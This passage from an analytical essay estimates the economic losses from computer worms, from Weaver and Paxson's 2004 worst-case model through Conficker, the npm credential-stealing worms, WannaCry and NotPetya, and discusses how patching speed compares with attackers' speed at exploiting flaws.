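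The baseline estimate of $52 billion was a little under 0.5% of American output in 2004 and about 0.12% of world output. The higher estimate was less than 0.25% of world output. Two specialists who set out to describe the worst plausible worm, backed by a hostile state and carrying a destructive payload, therefore estimated a direct loss well below catastrophic scale. The loss would have reached that scale in 2004 only if the average loss per machine had been about $8,800, more than eight times the baseline figure.

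The model also gives reason to doubt some of the historical estimates. At $1,040 per machine, mi2g's figure of $38.5 billion for MyDoom would be the cost of ruining 37 million computers. MyDoom's main version didn't erase its victims' data, so the loss per machine should have been much smaller. Mi2g's figure isn't fully comparable with the model's, because it covers worldwide losses and may include indirect ones. Even so, it is hard to believe that an email worm with no destructive payload did three-quarters as much damage as the worst attack Weaver and Paxson considered plausible.

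### What the estimate left out

Weaver and Paxson counted only lost working time, repairs, lost data and damaged equipment. They excluded secondary losses, such as a customer's losses when its supplier stops work, because these are hard to estimate and others had often exaggerated them. They also excluded any effects on critical infrastructure. Bradner (2004) reports in *Estimating the cost of a Windows Armageddon* that they put the cost of damage to home computers at zero.

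Stuart Staniford, who had written with Weaver and Paxson on how fast worms could spread, was originally a third author. Bekker reports that he withdrew his name because he thought they had set the damage too low, and Bradner adds that Staniford thought it could be "substantially larger". Neither Bekker nor Bradner gives a figure from Staniford or identifies which part of the estimate he rejected, but every exclusion lowers the total, so he had good grounds to think it too low. Weaver and Paxson wrote of "$50 billion or more", which suggests that they did not regard the baseline as an upper limit.

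Other readers thought the figure too high. Donelan, who had announced the paper on a mailing list for network operators, asked there how much a worm would really add to companies' costs, since many already rebuilt their Windows computers a few times a year and had budgeted for it. This objection affects little of the total, because restoration makes up only $20 of the $1,040. A planned rebuild also doesn't destroy unsaved work or stop every department on the same day. Bradner reported that some members of the list disputed the $50 billion, and remarked that even half of it would be a lot of money.

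A more serious weakness is that the estimate assumes the same cost per machine no matter how many fail. Downtime accounts for more than half of the baseline cost, and its length depends on how quickly someone can repair the computer. A company that loses 20 machines can call in a technician and borrow spares, but when 50 million machines fail together, their owners compete for the same technicians, and about five million of the machines need new hardware under the baseline assumptions. If this made each outage ten times as long, downtime would cost $5,600 per machine and the total would rise to about $304 billion. That is still below the catastrophic threshold for 2004, but close enough that secondary losses could plausibly have made up the difference.

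### The larger scenarios from the insurance market

Insurers have since produced higher figures. In 2019 the Cyber Risk Management project, a research group in Singapore whose partners included Lloyd's of London, imagined an attack called Bashe using ransomware, which encrypts data so that criminals can demand payment for its return. In the scenario, the attack hits 600,000 businesses within 24 hours and costs the world almost $200 billion, or about $330,000 per business, according to the University of Delaware's *Concerted Global Cyber Attack Could Disrupt Global Economy*. The total is close to Weaver and Paxson's higher case, which is nearly $200 billion in 2025 dollars.

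The losses in Lloyd's own scenarios are much larger because the scenarios cover the systems that depend on computers. The 2015 blackout scenario ($243 billion to more than $1 trillion) includes losses from the power failure, and the 2023 scenario ($3.5 trillion) includes losses that spread from the financial system. Weaver and Paxson left out these kinds of loss. The 2023 total is well above the line, but it covers five years, so the average annual loss is $700 billion, which is less than 1% of world output.

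Johansmeyer objects that the two Lloyd's scenarios extrapolate from too little data. This objection applies less to Weaver and Paxson, who did not start from earlier losses. They calculated their total from a handful of quantities, and anyone who doubts their figure for the cost of a day's lost work can replace it and repeat the calculation.

Johansmeyer's own list has the opposite limitation, because it includes no event that combines 50 million infected machines with a payload designed to ruin them. It contains worms that reached millions of machines without destroying them, and a few destructive attacks that reached far fewer. The list is therefore evidence that such an event is rare, but much weaker evidence of how much one would cost. The nearest precedent for damage to hardware is the Chernobyl virus of 1998, which could erase a disk and leave a computer unable to start, and Johansmeyer's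 figure for that event is a guess. He accepts that an event far more extreme than any so far is possible, but doubts that it would be truly devastating.

### The assumptions in 2026

The assumptions behind the 2004 estimate have changed in different directions, so adjusting it for inflation would not bring it up to date. Office computers are harder to reach than they were. Bradner noted in June 2004 that Microsoft's coming update to Windows XP would turn off by default features that earlier versions had turned on, and the update also switched on the built-in firewall. Windows now installs most patches automatically. But large vulnerable populations still exist. The 32.5 million PHP services that still looked vulnerable after the emergency update of October 2026 are of the same order of magnitude as Weaver and Paxson's 50 million machines. These PHP services are mostly web servers, and one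 server may support a business with many employees.

The expected hardware loss has probably fallen. Weaver and Paxson had recommended that owners physically prevent changes to a computer's start-up software where they could, and manufacturers have since made most machines check a digital signature before accepting such a change. Data loss is harder to judge. Many companies now keep their files with cloud providers, which protects them if an office computer fails, but one provider's failure can affect thousands of customers. Ransomware criminals have also learned to find and destroy backups first.

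Two of the estimate's exclusions, home computers and secondary losses, now look harder to defend. Many people work from home, so valuing home computers at zero would omit much lost work. Hospitals, factories and payment systems also depend more on networked computers than they did in 2004, which raises the secondary losses. NotPetya, which made data unrecoverable at several large companies in 2017, provided a partial test of the model's restoration and downtime costs.

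The worst-case estimate also depends heavily on its assumption about the attacker. Weaver and Paxson imagined a state that wanted to destroy as much as it could and was willing to use its best zero-days to do it. Few people who could write a good worm have wanted that. Weaver and Ellis made the same point about Witty when they wondered why an attacker with no particular grudge would corrupt 12,000 machines he could have kept control of and used.

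## Conficker and the npm worms, which were built for gain

Someone who writes a worm for money, spying or reputation usually gains more from working machines than from ruined ones. They can use a working computer to send spam or steal passwords, or rent it to other criminals. Erasing it would end that income and alert the owner at once. According to this incentive account, most worms spared their hosts because destroying them would have left the worms' writers worse off.

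Conficker and the worms that have spread through the npm software registry since 2025 are good tests of this account, because their creators could have destroyed data on many machines and mostly didn't.

### Who writes worms, and why

*A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists the payloads that worms had carried or might carry, and the motives of the people who might release them. Several payloads fit the incentive account well. SoBig installed software that let spammers send mail through its victims' computers. Other worms could search for credit card numbers, or let their makers sell access to particular victims' computers.

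But in 2003 it was by far most common for a worm to carry no payload, or one that didn't work. An author who wanted money would have included a working payload, so the incentive account explains many early worms poorly. Curiosity often explains them better. Morris's worm was an experiment that escaped, and ILOVEYOU's author was a student who had proposed it as a thesis project.

Weaver and his co-authors also listed people who would want to cause damage, including terrorists, states at war, political protesters and disturbed individuals with a grievance. Even an attacker who wants money could profit from damage by betting on a fall in the financial markets and then causing an economic disaster. The incentive explanation therefore applies only to worm authors who need their victims' machines to keep working.

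### How many machines Conficker's operator controlled

Conficker began to spread on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw it used. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, estimates that between 5 and 13 million computers were infected a year later. The infected computers formed a botnet, a network that one operator can command.

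The operator had less control than these numbers suggest. Each day, early versions of the worm generated a list of 250 domain names and checked them for new instructions. Researchers worked out how to predict the lists. The Conficker Working Group, an informal alliance of companies, researchers and domain registries, then registered or blocked the names before the operator could use them.

In early 2009 the author released a version of Conficker that generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 top-level domains and let infected machines update each other directly. It reached about a million computers. Several million others kept older versions, which still depended on the blocked names, so the operator probably had dependable control only of the machines running the new version.

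A million machines was still a large botnet. Weaver and colleagues had warned that someone with 100,000 to a million machines could simultaneously attack the Internet's naming system, the sites that distribute software updates and the channels defenders use to respond. Conficker's operator made only one known commercial use of the botnet. On 7 April 2009, an update installed Waledac, a spam program, and a fake antivirus product that pressed people to pay for it. The update was programmed to remove itself on 3 May, which made it look as though the botnet had been rented out for a fixed period.

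### Why the operator did so little

One explanation is that the operator did not want to destroy anything. Mark Bowden, a journalist who wrote a book about the worm, told PBS that its purpose was to use computers, not to hurt them. According to KALW (2011), the Working Group also came to think that the creator had little interest in mass destruction. The April update supports this view. But a thief with a million computers would normally keep stealing, so something else must explain why the spam and fraud stopped.

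Bowden later argued that the botnet had attracted too much attention. Bekker (2019), in *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned*, summarises his account, which drew on a little-read 2015 article in a US government journal. According to the article, Ukrainian criminals created the worm, but it grew far larger than they had wanted and became "too hot to use". The timing only partly fits, because scrutiny did not stop the operator immediately. Specialists and journalists had been watching for 1 April 2009, when the new version would start using its longer list of names, and the operator still rented out the botnet six days later.

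Fear of arrest is a narrower version of the same explanation. The first version of Conficker checked for a Ukrainian keyboard, which led some analysts to think the author wanted to avoid breaking local law. The next version dropped the check. Prosecutors eventually charged several Ukrainians and a Swede, but we can't infer from the charges what the operator feared in 2009. Rodney Joffe, a leading member of the Working Group, rejected the idea that fear of the police had kept the botnet dormant. He told The Register (2010) that Conficker was still causing enormous problems. The site also reported that the programs Conficker had installed came from different gangs, a sign of trade between criminals.

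Conficker's authors may also have run out of customers. In InternetNews.com's *Researchers: Conficker Still an Active Threat*, Roel Schouwenberg of the security company Kaspersky said that they had leased the botnet to the Waledac operation and then seemed to have abandoned it. The lease is good evidence that access was for sale, but there is no comparable evidence that they looked for another buyer and failed to find one.

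Members of the Working Group gave much of the credit to their own blocking. The blocking probably protected the machines with older versions, but it can't explain why the operator did so little with the million machines that could update each other. The Rendon Group also observes that Conficker's author didn't seem to try very hard.

The best-supported explanation is that criminals wanted money and lost interest once the botnet became too conspicuous or too much trouble to run. But the outcome depended on what the person in control wanted. Several specialists told the Rendon Group they worried that a state or a skilled hacker could take over the botnet, and a new operator might have had other aims.

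### Two estimates of Conficker's cost

Johansmeyer's figure of $9.1 billion for Conficker also appears in an analysis quoted in *Conficker's estimated economic cost?* (Webster, 2009). The analysis extrapolated the figure from the average cost of earlier attacks and included the cost of security software and of fighting the worm. It also gave a lower figure of about $200 million, based on a single source that counted fewer than 200,000 infected machines.

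The low estimate is about $1,000 per machine. At that rate, $9.1 billion would mean about nine million machines, so the two estimates may differ mainly in their infection counts. A count of 200,000 is certainly too low, and $1,000 per machine looks too high because it is close to the figure used in the 2004 worst-case model for a worm designed to ruin its hosts, whereas Conficker hid in the background and left most computers usable.

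At $20 per machine, the restoration cost in that model, cleaning 5 to 13 million machines would have cost between $100 million and $260 million. The true total was probably higher, because this leaves out lost work, new security software and the defenders' time, but it could still have been far below $9.1 billion. A much lower figure would change the history of losses, since Conficker accounts for about 40% of the total that Johansmeyer records after 2007 and wouldn't have qualified for his list at $200 million.

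### Credential theft through npm

JavaScript programmers use npm to download packages, ready-made pieces of software that they build into their own programs. GitHub, which runs the npm registry, explains in *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) how worms like Shai-Hulud spread. When a programmer installs an infected package, the malicious code searches the computer for tokens, credentials that let software act on a person's behalf. The code can use these tokens to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages, which other programmers then install.

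The first wave, in September 2025, stole credentials for GitHub and for the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an official US alert. CISA counted more than 500 infected packages, while CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) counted more than 180. The counts probably differ because one package can have several infected versions. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports 195 packages and more than 500 versions, from dozens of accounts.

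A second wave in November was larger. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 packages, with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads. Unit 42 (2025), a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found more than 25,000 malicious repositories, or online project folders, across about 350 user accounts. The wave might have grown further without mistakes in the worm's code, according to CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack*.

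Another wave in May 2026 affected 314 packages, according to IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda*, and the worm's code became public the day after the wave began. In August another worm, ChainDrop, infected more than 430 packages with a combined two billion installations a month, Muncaster (2026) reported in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, gave a much higher count.

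The npm worms fit the incentive account better than Conficker does, because the attackers used their access immediately. Stolen credentials spread the worms and remain valuable for later crimes. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* reports that a ransomware group had announced a partnership with TeamPCP, the group that claimed responsibility for the May wave, and suggests that the attackers were moving from theft towards extortion.

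### What the registry's operator could stop

Nobody could delete Slammer from a central point because it passed directly from one machine to another. The npm worms, however, depend on a registry that GitHub controls. In September 2025, the company removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm, according to *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*.

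Removal can now be very fast. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that on 8 October 2026, researchers spotted an infected release of a package from Tensorlake, a cloud company, about 11 minutes after it appeared. The package had about 12,000 downloads a week, or about 13 every 11 minutes. The packages in the ChainDrop wave together had about 46,000 installations a minute. Many of those would have used older, clean versions, but an 11-minute delay could still have exposed far more people.

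Automatically blocking every suspicious upload would disrupt legitimate publishers. GitHub says that programmers publish over 30,000 packages a day and that hundreds of new ones contain malicious code. A person checks each detection before the company acts, because a false-alarm rate of even 1% would affect hundreds of legitimate publishers daily.

Scanning also misses some malicious code. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that four releases got past npm's scanner in September 2026, although researchers had already documented their payload. A month later, investigators found another worm in 42 GitHub repositories, with activity going back to July. IlSoftware.it explains that the worm's files were too large for GitHub's code search to index.

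Deleting an infected package stops new infections from that copy, but the attackers keep the credentials they stole. Victims have to revoke those credentials themselves, and some of the worms' authors have tried to make revoking them dangerous.

### What happens when the theft fails

The November 2025 worm had a destructive fallback that the first wave lacked. If it found no valid npm or GitHub credentials, it tried to erase the files in the user's home directory, according to Kaspersky's *Shai Hulud 2.0, now with a wiper flavor*. It is unclear how many people lost files this way.

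This follows from the incentive account, since the worm's author spared a machine only while it was useful to him. A computer with no usable credentials was worth little to him, so he lost almost nothing by destroying its files. He may have wanted to remove evidence or simply to do harm.

A later version, found in February 2026, could erase the home directory if it lost access to both GitHub and npm, but its authors had left that function switched off, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026). The function was active in the May wave. Akamai found that the worm monitored a stolen token and erased the victim's home directory as soon as someone revoked it. Mishcon de Reya describes a similar "hostage token" in the Tensorlake release.

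Weaver and colleagues anticipated this in 2003 when they described a coercive payload, which does no damage unless someone tries to remove the worm. Such a payload protects the worm author's income only if victims know about it. A victim who doesn't know will revoke the token as usual and lose the files, and the worm's author gains nothing.

The fallback therefore shows that an author's restraint can depend on the plan succeeding. It also means a good defence can cause damage. If GitHub revoked thousands of stolen tokens at once to stop a worm like the one in May, it could set off the eraser on every infected machine still running. Defenders can avoid this by cleaning or disconnecting machines first, but that gives the thieves more time to use what they stole. Programmers usually keep copies of their code on other computers, which limits the loss from an erased home directory, but an office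 worker or a hospital might lose much more.

### Attackers who wanted damage

The incentive explanation doesn't apply to everyone who has released a worm. At least four of the 18 worms and viruses on Johansmeyer's list were designed to damage data: Chernobyl, Klez, ILOVEYOU and NotPetya. Witty, which is not on the list, was too. WannaCry made files unreadable, but apparently for ransom. Destructive authors have therefore been a minority, but not a tiny one.

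Few worm writers seem to have had both the wish to do damage and the means to do it on a large scale. Weaver and colleagues thought that few individuals have the patience and care needed to write a truly destructive, well-optimised worm. ILOVEYOU, written by a student, relied on people opening an attachment. Witty's author was skilled but chose a small target. States have both the skill and the patience, and NotPetya is the clearest case of a state using a worm to destroy data.

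## WannaCry, patching and the switch that stopped the spread

The United States blames North Korea for WannaCry, a worm that struck more than 200,000 computers in May 2017. Like Slammer, it spread on its own, but it also encrypted victims' files and demanded $300 in Bitcoin to restore them. The attackers collected very little ransom, but that did almost nothing to limit the damage. Accounts of why WannaCry cost only a few billion dollars still tend to mention it alongside two other facts, that many machines already had the patch and that a researcher triggered an off-switch by accident.

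### From patch to outbreak in 59 days

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows file-sharing software. Unusually, the company credited nobody with finding the flaw, according to Quartz's *Inside the digital heist that terrorized the world*. Exactly a month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of hacking tools, allegedly stolen from the US National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited the flaw that Microsoft had just patched. WannaCry began to spread using EternalBlue at about 8 a.m. UTC on Friday 12 May.

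At about 2:30 that afternoon, Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, found reports of infected hospitals across the country. Writing as MalwareTech (2017) in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, he explains that he ran a copy of the worm, saw it try to contact an unregistered web address, and promptly registered it. He did this routinely, and had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year to count infected machines and sometimes to cut off their operators, as the Conficker Working Group had done.

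WannaCry used its address differently. Each new copy tried to contact the address before doing anything else. It stopped if it got a response, and otherwise encrypted the machine's files and looked for more victims. By registering the address roughly six hours into the outbreak, Hutchins had therefore disabled every new copy that could reach it, but he didn't know this. At about 6:30 p.m. a colleague told him that the registration had set off the encryption. He learned from another researcher's tweet that it had actually prevented encryption, and confirmed this by infecting his own test machine. *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, dates the off-switch to the evening, probably because of this delay.

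Hutchins thinks the attackers wanted to detect researchers' test systems, some of which answer every request, even those to addresses that don't exist. In *WannaCry Aftershock*, a study for the security company Sophos, Mackenzie also considers this more likely than a deliberate off-switch.

### The damage to hospitals and the total cost

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and some other services for England's National Health Service (NHS), although the NHS was not a specific target. The worm locked staff out of machines at 34 of these trusts. The other 46 reported disruption without infection, some because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution and others because they shared records with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 595 general practices.

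NHS England, which led the response, counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,494, excluding appointments at general practices. At least 139 patients with suspected cancer had an urgent referral cancelled. Five hospitals diverted ambulances, and two were still doing so four days later. The National Audit Office found that NHS organisations had reported no harm to patients. But NHS England relied on trusts to report harm through their usual channels, and staff might never trace the effects of a delayed cancer diagnosis to WannaCry.

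Estimates of WannaCry's worldwide cost run from $4 billion to $8 billion. Johansmeyer traces the lower figure to Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* gives about $8 billion, citing a 2019 article in the Harvard Business Review. But BetaNews' *How large would the financial losses get* had already reported more than $8 billion in 2017, in a story on a study by Lloyd's and Cyence, so the higher figure may also come from Cyence.

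The $4 billion estimate works out to $20,000 for each of the 200,000 infected computers, about 20 times the baseline in Weaver and Paxson's worst-case model. The estimate may be too high, but the count of infected computers also leaves out places like the 46 trusts that lost services without reporting an infection.

### What the patch, the switch and the failed ransom contributed

Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected had Windows machines that lacked the patch or were too old to receive it. NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had told trusts on 17 March and again on 28 April to install the patch, but it could not force them to. Mackenzie reports that more than 97% of WannaCry detections came from Windows 7, for which a patch had existed for two months. Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, took much of the blame at the time but ran on only about 5% of NHS equipment.

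There seems to be no published estimate of how many infections the patch prevented. To make one, researchers would need to know how many patched machines the worm could otherwise have reached, since firewalls shielded many patched machines anyway.

Hutchins's employer, Kryptos Logic, estimated the effect of the switch in *WannaCry* (2017), published two weeks after the outbreak. The paper suggests that the worm disrupted a few hundred thousand machines before Hutchins registered the address. Another 2 to 3 million then caught the worm without losing their files. The company estimated that the switch averted 14 to 16 million infections, but this figure includes repeated infections of the same machines. It thought the worm could plausibly have reached tens of millions of machines without the switch.

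On these figures, the switch spared roughly ten times as many machines as the payload damaged. The company had an interest in a high number, and its count may also overstate the benefit because owners had no reason to act on a harmless infection, while a ransom demand would have led many to disconnect their machines or install the patch. By the Sunday evening after the attack, 44% of English general practices had applied the necessary patches.

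The company's year-end review, also called *WannaCry* (2017), guessed that losses without the switch could easily have reached tens of billions of dollars. That is around $1,000 for each of tens of millions of machines, close to Weaver and Paxson's baseline. Losses would have reached $1 trillion if 50 million machines had averaged $20,000 each. An average that high is unlikely because many of the later infections were on poorly maintained machines, particularly in China. But at least 250 companies worth more than $1 billion each also had machines that contacted the switch, so the average could have been well above $1,000.

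The switch was fragile. Attackers repeatedly flooded the servers behind the address with traffic, and the worm could have resumed its damage if those servers had gone offline. By 14 May someone, apparently not the original authors, had also made a version that ignored the switch. In the last three months of 2018, Sophos blocked 5.1 million infection attempts, and the original worm accounted for only 40 of them. Mackenzie's team obtained 2,725 of the altered versions. All of them ignored the switch, but the part that encrypts files was also damaged, so they spread without locking anything. A version that ignored the switch and could still encrypt files could have caused a second outbreak on unpatched machines, as Hutchins had warned the day after the first.

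The attackers received 338 payments worth about $142,000, according to The Register's *WannaCrypt victims paid out over $140k in Bitcoin to get files unscrambled* (2017). THE Journal's *Ransomware Extorts $25 Million in Payments over 2 Years* (2017) ranks WannaCry 11th among ransomware by income, far behind Locky at $7.8 million. One reason is that the worm mostly hit large organisations, which often had backups, according to The Conversation's *How WannaCry caused global panic*. Paying was also useless because the attackers didn't monitor payments or provide a way to decrypt the files.

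Ransom payments could not have been a large part of the loss. If the owners of all 200,000 machines had paid $300 per machine, the total would have been $60 million, or 1.5% of the lower loss estimate. A ransom scheme that worked might have reduced the damage, because victims without backups could have bought their files back. The poor return may have discouraged the attackers from trying again, though nobody outside the group knows.

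### The race between patching and attack

How far a patch has shrunk the vulnerable population depends on how long it has been available. Suppose owners install it at a steady rate and half have done so after *h* days. The share of machines still vulnerable after *t* days is then

*v* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

A worm that picks addresses at random finds victims at a rate proportional to *v*, the share of vulnerable machines still unpatched. A later outbreak is therefore slower as well as smaller, because more owners have patched. If each infected machine would infect *R* others with no machines patched, the outbreak dies out once *v* is below 1/*R*. This threshold is very low for a fast worm. A machine infected with Witty could have infected about 40 others, so owners would have had to patch 97.5% of the vulnerable machines to prevent an outbreak altogether. Patching does little to protect unpatched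 machines from a worm that fast.

The table applies the formula to five worms, using two recent estimates of the median time to patch, 43 and 87 days.

| Worm | From disclosure to outbreak | Machines infected | Still unpatched if *h* = 43 | Still unpatched if *h* = 87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witty | 1 day | about 12,000 | 98% | 99% |
| Blaster | about 4 weeks | 8 million or more | 64% | 80% |
| Conficker | 4 weeks | 5–13 million after a year | 64% | 80% |
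| WannaCry | 59 days | a few hundred thousand before the switch | 39% | 62% |
| Slammer | about 6 months | 75,000 or more | 5% | 24% |

The percentages only illustrate the effect of delay. Owners may have patched at quite different speeds in 2003, and they don't patch at a steady rate. Many act in the first few days, as they did after the PHP update of October 2026, and some never do. Kryptos Logic found that organisations were still setting up new computers from copies of Windows made before the patch, so WannaCry could infect a new machine before its first update.

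The delay also explains little of the difference in size between these outbreaks. Witty appeared soonest after disclosure but infected the fewest machines, because so few were vulnerable to it.

### Defences after 2003

In the years after Slammer and Blaster, several changes protected most home computers from worms that scan the Internet for victims. Windows turned on its firewall by default, patching became automatic, and many households got routers that use address translation, which lets several computers share one public address. These routers normally discard unexpected messages from outside because they have no record of which computer should receive them.

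In Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin observed that there had been no big Internet-clogging worm for several years. Among the reasons, he said, were address translation and personal firewalls, which make it difficult for a worm to scan for victims. He didn't claim that such worms were gone for good, and Conficker began to spread in the month of the Morris worm's anniversary.

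Home routers and Internet-facing firewalls do little once a worm is inside a network. WannaCry used a file-sharing feature that many offices leave open between their own computers, and it travelled over the network connecting NHS sites. The National Audit Office concluded that properly managed firewalls would have protected even unpatched trusts, but large organisations found this kind of maintenance hard. Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 had more staff than the median trust, and some trusts told the auditors that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows. Automatic updates didn't help with medical equipment such as MRI scanners, because only the suppliers could update it, and some of it ran on Windows XP.

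### Patching and exploitation in 2025 and 2026

Recent figures suggest that organisations patch too slowly and may be getting slower. In Verizon's annual study of data breaches, the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days, CyberScoop reports. Organisations in the study had fully patched only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier. The latest edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and for the first time in the study's 19-year history, software flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in. Verizon's researchers attributed this more to patching backlogs than to attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

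The credit-rating company Moody's found that flaws attackers were known to be using took a median of 87 days to patch (Infosecurity Magazine, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The testing company Synack reported that the average repair time fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025 (Help Net Security, *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours*, 2026). But Synack's customers pay for security testing, so they are probably better than average at acting on the results.

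Attackers have become much faster at exploiting flaws. Google's researchers measured an average of 63 days from disclosure to first use in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the 2025 average at minus seven days, meaning that attackers on average used a flaw a week before its patch came out. The Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, shows the average falling from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*.

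The Zero Day Clock probably exaggerates the recent fall. It counts only flaws known to have been exploited, as Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* explains, and a flaw disclosed in 2026 hasn't yet had time to show a delay of a year. Such averages also leave out most flaws, since Google found that attackers had used only one in 431 of those disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Still, Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of the year, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month.

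AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, according to Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026). The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* reports that a single researcher used AI to find the PHP flaws of October 2026 in a week, in code that had been vulnerable for more than ten years. Defenders who find a flaw first can repair it before anyone attacks, but each discovery adds to the patches that owners must install. The number of flaws disclosed per month doubled between January and August 2026.

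A patch also shows attackers where the flaw is. In May 2026, researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to study a patch for Drupal, a program for running websites, and had a working attack 51 minutes after the patch was released, according to SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*. A person had to step in once when the model got stuck. By the article's estimate, an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days. Most organisations can't safely change a live system in 51 minutes, because they have to test the patch, make backups and get approval.

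Attackers are therefore gaining in the period between disclosure and repair. AI may eventually help defenders more by removing flaws before attackers find them. So far, though, attackers' use of zero-days has also risen, from eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. If someone released a worm a day after a flaw became public, patches would protect few of its targets. Its reach would depend mostly on how many machines ran the flawed software and how many of those it could contact.

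Fast attacks don't always do great damage. In 2026 an attacker used automated tools against PaperCut, a program that manages office printing, and broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* reports that the campaign reached 395 organisations in 48 countries, but the attacker is known to have gained administrator control of the wider network at only 12 of them.

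## NotPetya, a destructive worm released by a state

On 27 June 2017, just over six weeks after WannaCry, the NotPetya worm destroyed data across Ukraine and in more than 60 other countries. NotPetya was a wiper, malicious software designed to make data or machines permanently unusable. Its makers almost certainly worked for Russian military intelligence. The losses still stayed far below catastrophic scale, and the explanations that fit Slammer and Conficker don't apply, because NotPetya's payload worked and its makers had no interest in keeping their victims' computers running.

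### From an accounting program to company networks

Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* reconstructs the operation from forensic reports and interviews with Ukrainian specialists. Development took about six months. By May 2017 the attackers had broken into Intellect Services, the Ukrainian firm that makes M.E.Doc, a popular accounting program. At least one of the firm's servers had not been updated since 2013. The attackers first used their access to spread a program called XData, which infected 134 victims and may have been a trial. On 22 June they hid NotPetya in an M.E.Doc update, and five days later they activated it on every machine that had installed the update.

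NotPetya copied itself from those machines through their networks, using the same leaked exploit as WannaCry, then encrypted the disks. It displayed a $300 ransom demand, but paying was useless because no decryption key existed.

WannaCry had searched the whole Internet for new victims. According to *NotPetya (2017)*, a case summary from the NATO-backed cyber defence centre CCDCOE, NotPetya's creators apparently meant it to spread only inside organisations' own networks, probably to limit it to its intended targets. But a multinational company's network may cover the world, so a firm that ran M.E.Doc in one Ukrainian office could lose computers in dozens of countries.

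Nobody has a good count of the infected machines. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR, 2018) put the number at about 200,000 worldwide. Maschmeyer puts it at 500,000 in Ukraine alone, but his source is one anonymous specialist who generalised from the companies he had helped.

The British and then the American government blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018. Russia denied it and pointed out that Russian computers were infected too, as Fortune (2018) reported. In October 2020 an American grand jury indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*, four of them had developed parts of NotPetya. The grand jury also accused the group, which researchers call Sandworm, of causing two blackouts in Ukraine. An indictment is only an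 accusation, but the Russian infections are weak evidence against it, because the worm's makers couldn't direct its spread once it was running.

### What NotPetya cost

The best-known victims are the drug company Merck, the Danish shipping company Maersk, and the delivery company FedEx, whose European subsidiary TNT Express was infected. Shields (2024), in *NotPetya Malware Attack*, repeats the usual loss figures of $870 million for Merck, $250 million to $300 million for Maersk, and $400 million for TNT. Mondelēz, which owns Cadbury, lost $188 million.

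Other sources give very different amounts for the same companies. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* puts FedEx's loss at roughly $1 billion and Merck's at nearly $2 billion. It bases the Merck figure on the company's insurance policies, so that figure may partly reflect how much cover Merck had bought. The Department of Justice's estimate is lower, at nearly $1 billion for TNT, a large American drug manufacturer and a Pennsylvania hospital group combined. Maersk's range of $200 million to $300 million is firmer because, according to Knake, the company reported it in its own accounts as lost revenue and cleanup costs.

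The White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion, a figure that Tom Bossert, formerly President Trump's most senior cybersecurity official, confirmed to WIRED (quoted in Xanni, 2018). The companies above and Ukraine together account for only $2 billion to $4 billion of this, so less prominent victims or firms that did business with them must have borne most of the total.

Economists have measured part of this second group. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared customers of the infected companies with similar firms that had no such supplier. The customers' profitability fell by 1.3 percentage points more, while the infected companies' own suppliers showed no comparable harm. By a conservative estimate, the customers lost $7.3 billion, about four times what the infected companies reported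 losing. Together, these losses come to roughly $9 billion, which is close to the White House figure, though the two totals may not cover the same losses.

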